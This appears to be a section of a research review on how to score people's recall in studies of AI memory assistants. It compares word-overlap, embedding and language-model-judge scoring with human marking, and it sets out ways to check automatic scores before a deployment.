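A method's performance depends heavily on whether people keep to the original words. Holmlund and colleagues had three to seven raters mark each retelling of a passage of about 75 words that the participant had heard in the same session. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human marking of 100 answers that an AI system gave to questions about long conversations. In *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students rated 120 pairs of comments on student essays for how similar the two comments were. Both comments in a pair concerned the same paragraph, so they shared a topic even when they made different points.

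The table shows how closely each kind of score correlated with human judgement. BLEU-1 is the version of BLEU that counts only single words.

| Method | Retold passages | Answers about conversations | Comments on essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.82 | 0.55 (F1), 0.42 (BLEU-1) | under 0.1 |
| Embeddings | 0.81 | – | up to 0.67 |
| Language model as judge | – | 0.83 | up to 0.81 |
| One human marker with another | 0.73 | – | 0.76 |

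Counting shared words worked well for short passages because people who remember a passage they have just heard repeat many of its words. Combining the count with an embedding measure raised the correlation only from 0.82 to 0.83. Shared words were almost useless for comments on essays, where two people can make the same point in different words. For someone's account of last week's conversation with a neighbour, their usefulness is probably somewhere in between. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* instructed people to reuse the story's words where possible. This makes a score based on wording fairer in the experiment, but people don't usually try to reuse the original words when telling a spouse what the doctor said.

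Large differences between participants also inflate the figures for retold passages. Holmlund and colleagues tested students, whose average age was 22, and patients with serious mental illness, whose average age was 50. A fifth of the patients' responses were under ten words long, such as "I don't remember". Almost any measure can distinguish such a response from a full retelling, but an assistant's effect on one person's recall is likely to be much smaller than that difference.

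The automatic scores in the table are not necessarily better than a person's, even when they correlate more strongly with human judgement than two people do with each other. The researchers compared the software with the average of several raters' scores, which contains less random error than one person's scores. In Holmlund and colleagues' study, individual raters correlated with the average at 0.83, the same as the software.

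Language models are the most promising scorers of short answers, but their errors still matter. Shu and colleagues' judge agreed with the human marking on 93 of 100 answers. It accepted five of the 29 answers that people had marked wrong, because it overlooked incomplete lists or mistakes about time. It rejected two of the 71 right answers because it did not recognise a paraphrase. If these rates held for human recall, the judge would credit about 97% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, so a real gain of ten percentage points would appear as about eight.

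### Tests outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from tidy texts, and much of it from young adults who recalled them immediately. Researchers have also scored recall automatically in older people's homes. Ashish and Turner (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, analysed data from 7,268 people who had heard short stories on their phones and retold them aloud. Software scored each retelling from 0 to 100 by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the story's. On the delayed retelling, people who reported a diagnosis of a memory problem or dementia averaged 48, and the others 63.

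The scores were still related to diagnosis after the analysis adjusted for how many words people spoke, so they reflect more than talkativeness. This is good evidence that the scores are related to memory problems, but it does not show how many facts anyone got right. Of the 12,075 people who enrolled, 35% had no recall scores from the first assessment, and this missing data may make people's memories look better than they are.

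*Validation of a Remote and Fully Automated Story Recall Task* also used text similarity with older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease, who tested themselves at home over seven or eight days. In *Logical Memory Performance and Speech Metrics in the California Cognitive Assessment Battery*, Hall, Blank and colleagues (2025) gave 772 people with an average age of 66.5 the same test at home on two days. Automatic keyword counts from the two days correlated at 0.77 for immediate recall and 0.79 for delayed recall. A useful score needs this consistency, but a score that missed every paraphrase could be just as consistent.

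In all three home studies, the researchers supplied the stories and did not score people's accounts of their own conversations against recordings. In real conversations, people interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and refer to things they both already know. The published figures therefore probably overstate the agreement to expect in a field study of a memory assistant.

### Errors that a high score can hide

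Similarity scores can miss negation, because adding "not" reverses a fact but hardly changes the wording. Suppose a pharmacist says "You should take the tablets with food" and the patient recalls "You should not take the tablets with food". The recall contains all seven of the original words, so its word-overlap F1 is 0.93. "Have them at mealtimes" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the original. Embedding similarity may also be high for the reversed instruction, because both sentences are about taking tablets with food. An entailment model or a judge is more likely to detect the reversal.

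Similarity scores can miss swapped names and wrong numbers. If Priya is lending Tom £300 and someone recalls "Tom is lending Priya £300", any measure that ignores word order gives full marks. Changing the sum to £3,000 means only one fewer matching word. Names are particularly important in studies of older people. *Enhanced sensitivity to plasma p-tau217 with proper names recall* (2026) reports that people in the earliest stage of Alzheimer's disease have particular trouble recalling the names of people and places. Only nine of the 50 idea units in the two standard stories it used are names, so the total score can hide this loss even when the stories are carefully scored by hand. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring names, numbers and dates separately.

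Scores based on coverage reward people for listing possibilities. Someone who says that the plumber is coming "Tuesday, or maybe Thursday, or was it Friday?" gets full credit for mentioning the right day. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues discourage this in their scoring of AI-written comments by matching each comment to at most one of the teacher's and counting unmatched comments against the score. The same rule would be unfair to a person who sums up three facts in one sentence, because the sentence could match only one of them. A simpler rule for recall is to credit a fact only if the person settles on an answer.

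**Plausible invention.** A woman who remembers that her friend went camping may add that it rained, although the friend never mentioned the weather. Panela and colleagues' method has no penalty for this, because it averages only over events in the record. In a separate recognition test, Georgiou and colleagues measured guessing by mixing true clauses from a story with plausible false ones written by a language model. If people accept 80% of the true clauses and 30% of the false ones, the estimated share that they remember is

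(0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.71

This assumes that people accept true clauses they have forgotten as often as false ones. Researchers can test an automatic judge in a similar way, by adding to its list a few plausible facts that nobody mentioned in the conversation. If the judge marks one as recalled, they can read what the participant recalled to find out whether the participant or the judge invented it.

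Speech recognition can miss words as well as mistake one word for another. *The Reliability and Clinical Validation of Automatically-Derived Verbal Memory Features* describes a test in which 138 people recalled lists of words aloud. The software's counts were on average seven words per person lower than the clinical scores, and over 14 words lower for 13 people. The coefficient of agreement was still 0.87, so a high coefficient does not rule out scores that are consistently too low.

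Missing punctuation can also cause errors. In one set of transcripts with little punctuation, van Genugten and Schacter's model often misclassified internal details as external and vice versa. When they punctuated 100 of these transcripts by hand, misclassification of internal details became undetectable, but some external details were still misclassified as internal.

Similarity scores reward matching wording, which is an especially serious problem in a study of a memory assistant because repeating the assistant's wording raises scores only for people who have the assistant. Suppose the record contains "Niall will replace the boiler valve on Friday". A man who has just read the assistant's summary says "Niall will replace the boiler valve", which has a word-overlap F1 of 0.86. A woman without the assistant says "On Friday the plumber, Niall, is putting a new valve in the boiler". She also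 remembered the day but scores only 0.57.

Repeating a summary while it is on the screen does not show memory. Someone who can repeat it a week later without help has remembered it, but a score based on wording will still exaggerate their advantage over someone who uses their own words. The keyword test of the memory glasses is open to this criticism because participants added to their answers immediately after reading a summary. A question that requires people to use the fact, such as "Can you have a hot bath on Thursday?", is harder to answer by repeating a phrase.

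### How to check a score in a deployment

Researchers should fix the scoring method, the version of the scoring model and its instructions before collecting any recalls, because they might otherwise choose, even unintentionally, the method that makes the assistant look best. They can try out alternatives on practice recalls excluded from the results. A model they can download and keep is the safest choice. They should also score some recalls several times, because Kleiman and colleagues found that the model they used gave scores that varied between runs and sometimes hallucinated.

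The next step is to draw a random sample of recalls from the deployment, including unclear and rambling ones, and have two people mark them from the audio recordings. The markers should not know the automatic scores or, as far as possible, who had the assistant. Researchers then need to compare the hand and automatic scores separately for recalls with and without the assistant. The invented results below show why this comparison is needed.

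| | Hand score | Automatic score | Automatic minus hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the earpiece | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
| With the earpiece | 53% | 57% | +4 points |
| Apparent benefit | 3 points | 11 points | +8 points |

The automatic scores are correct on average across the whole sample and could correlate strongly with the hand scores, yet they make the earpiece's benefit look almost four times as large as it is. Researchers can subtract this eight-point overestimate from the benefit measured in the full data, but they must then include the correction's uncertainty in the result.

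A small sample may not reveal an automatic judge's bias. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), two experts checked a judge that marked which of 138 facts AI models had included in their descriptions of videos. The experts' scores were on average 4.8 points higher than the judge's, with an interval from 0.8 points lower to 10.7 points higher. The paper reports no significant bias, but a bias of ten points would also fit the data. The gap was 7.2 points for one model and 2.5 for the other, so the judge may have been stricter with the first, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

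Suppose the gap between automatic and hand scores varies from recall to recall with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 25 hand-scored recalls from each condition, the margin of error for the difference in bias is about eight points either way. With 100, it is about four. An experiment designed to detect a gain of six points therefore needs the larger sample. The recalls should come from as many wearers as possible, because recalls from the same person tend to resemble one another.

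For each condition, researchers should report what share of the facts people recalled correctly, left out and got wrong, and how many of their statements the record does not support. Errors may be rare, so a random sample might contain only a handful. It makes sense to check by hand every error the software flags and a random sample of the facts it credits, because it will credit some of them wrongly.

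If the automatic scores fail this check, researchers could mark every recall by hand instead, which may be quite practical. Van Genugten and Schacter say that scoring one remembered event usually takes about ten minutes. At that rate, one person would need about 100 hours to mark all 600 recalls in the proposed experiment, which has 30 wearers with 20 conversations each. Having two people both mark the same 200 recalls would already take about 67 hours in total. Automatic scoring would save little time in a study of that size but could save a great deal in one with thousands of recalls.
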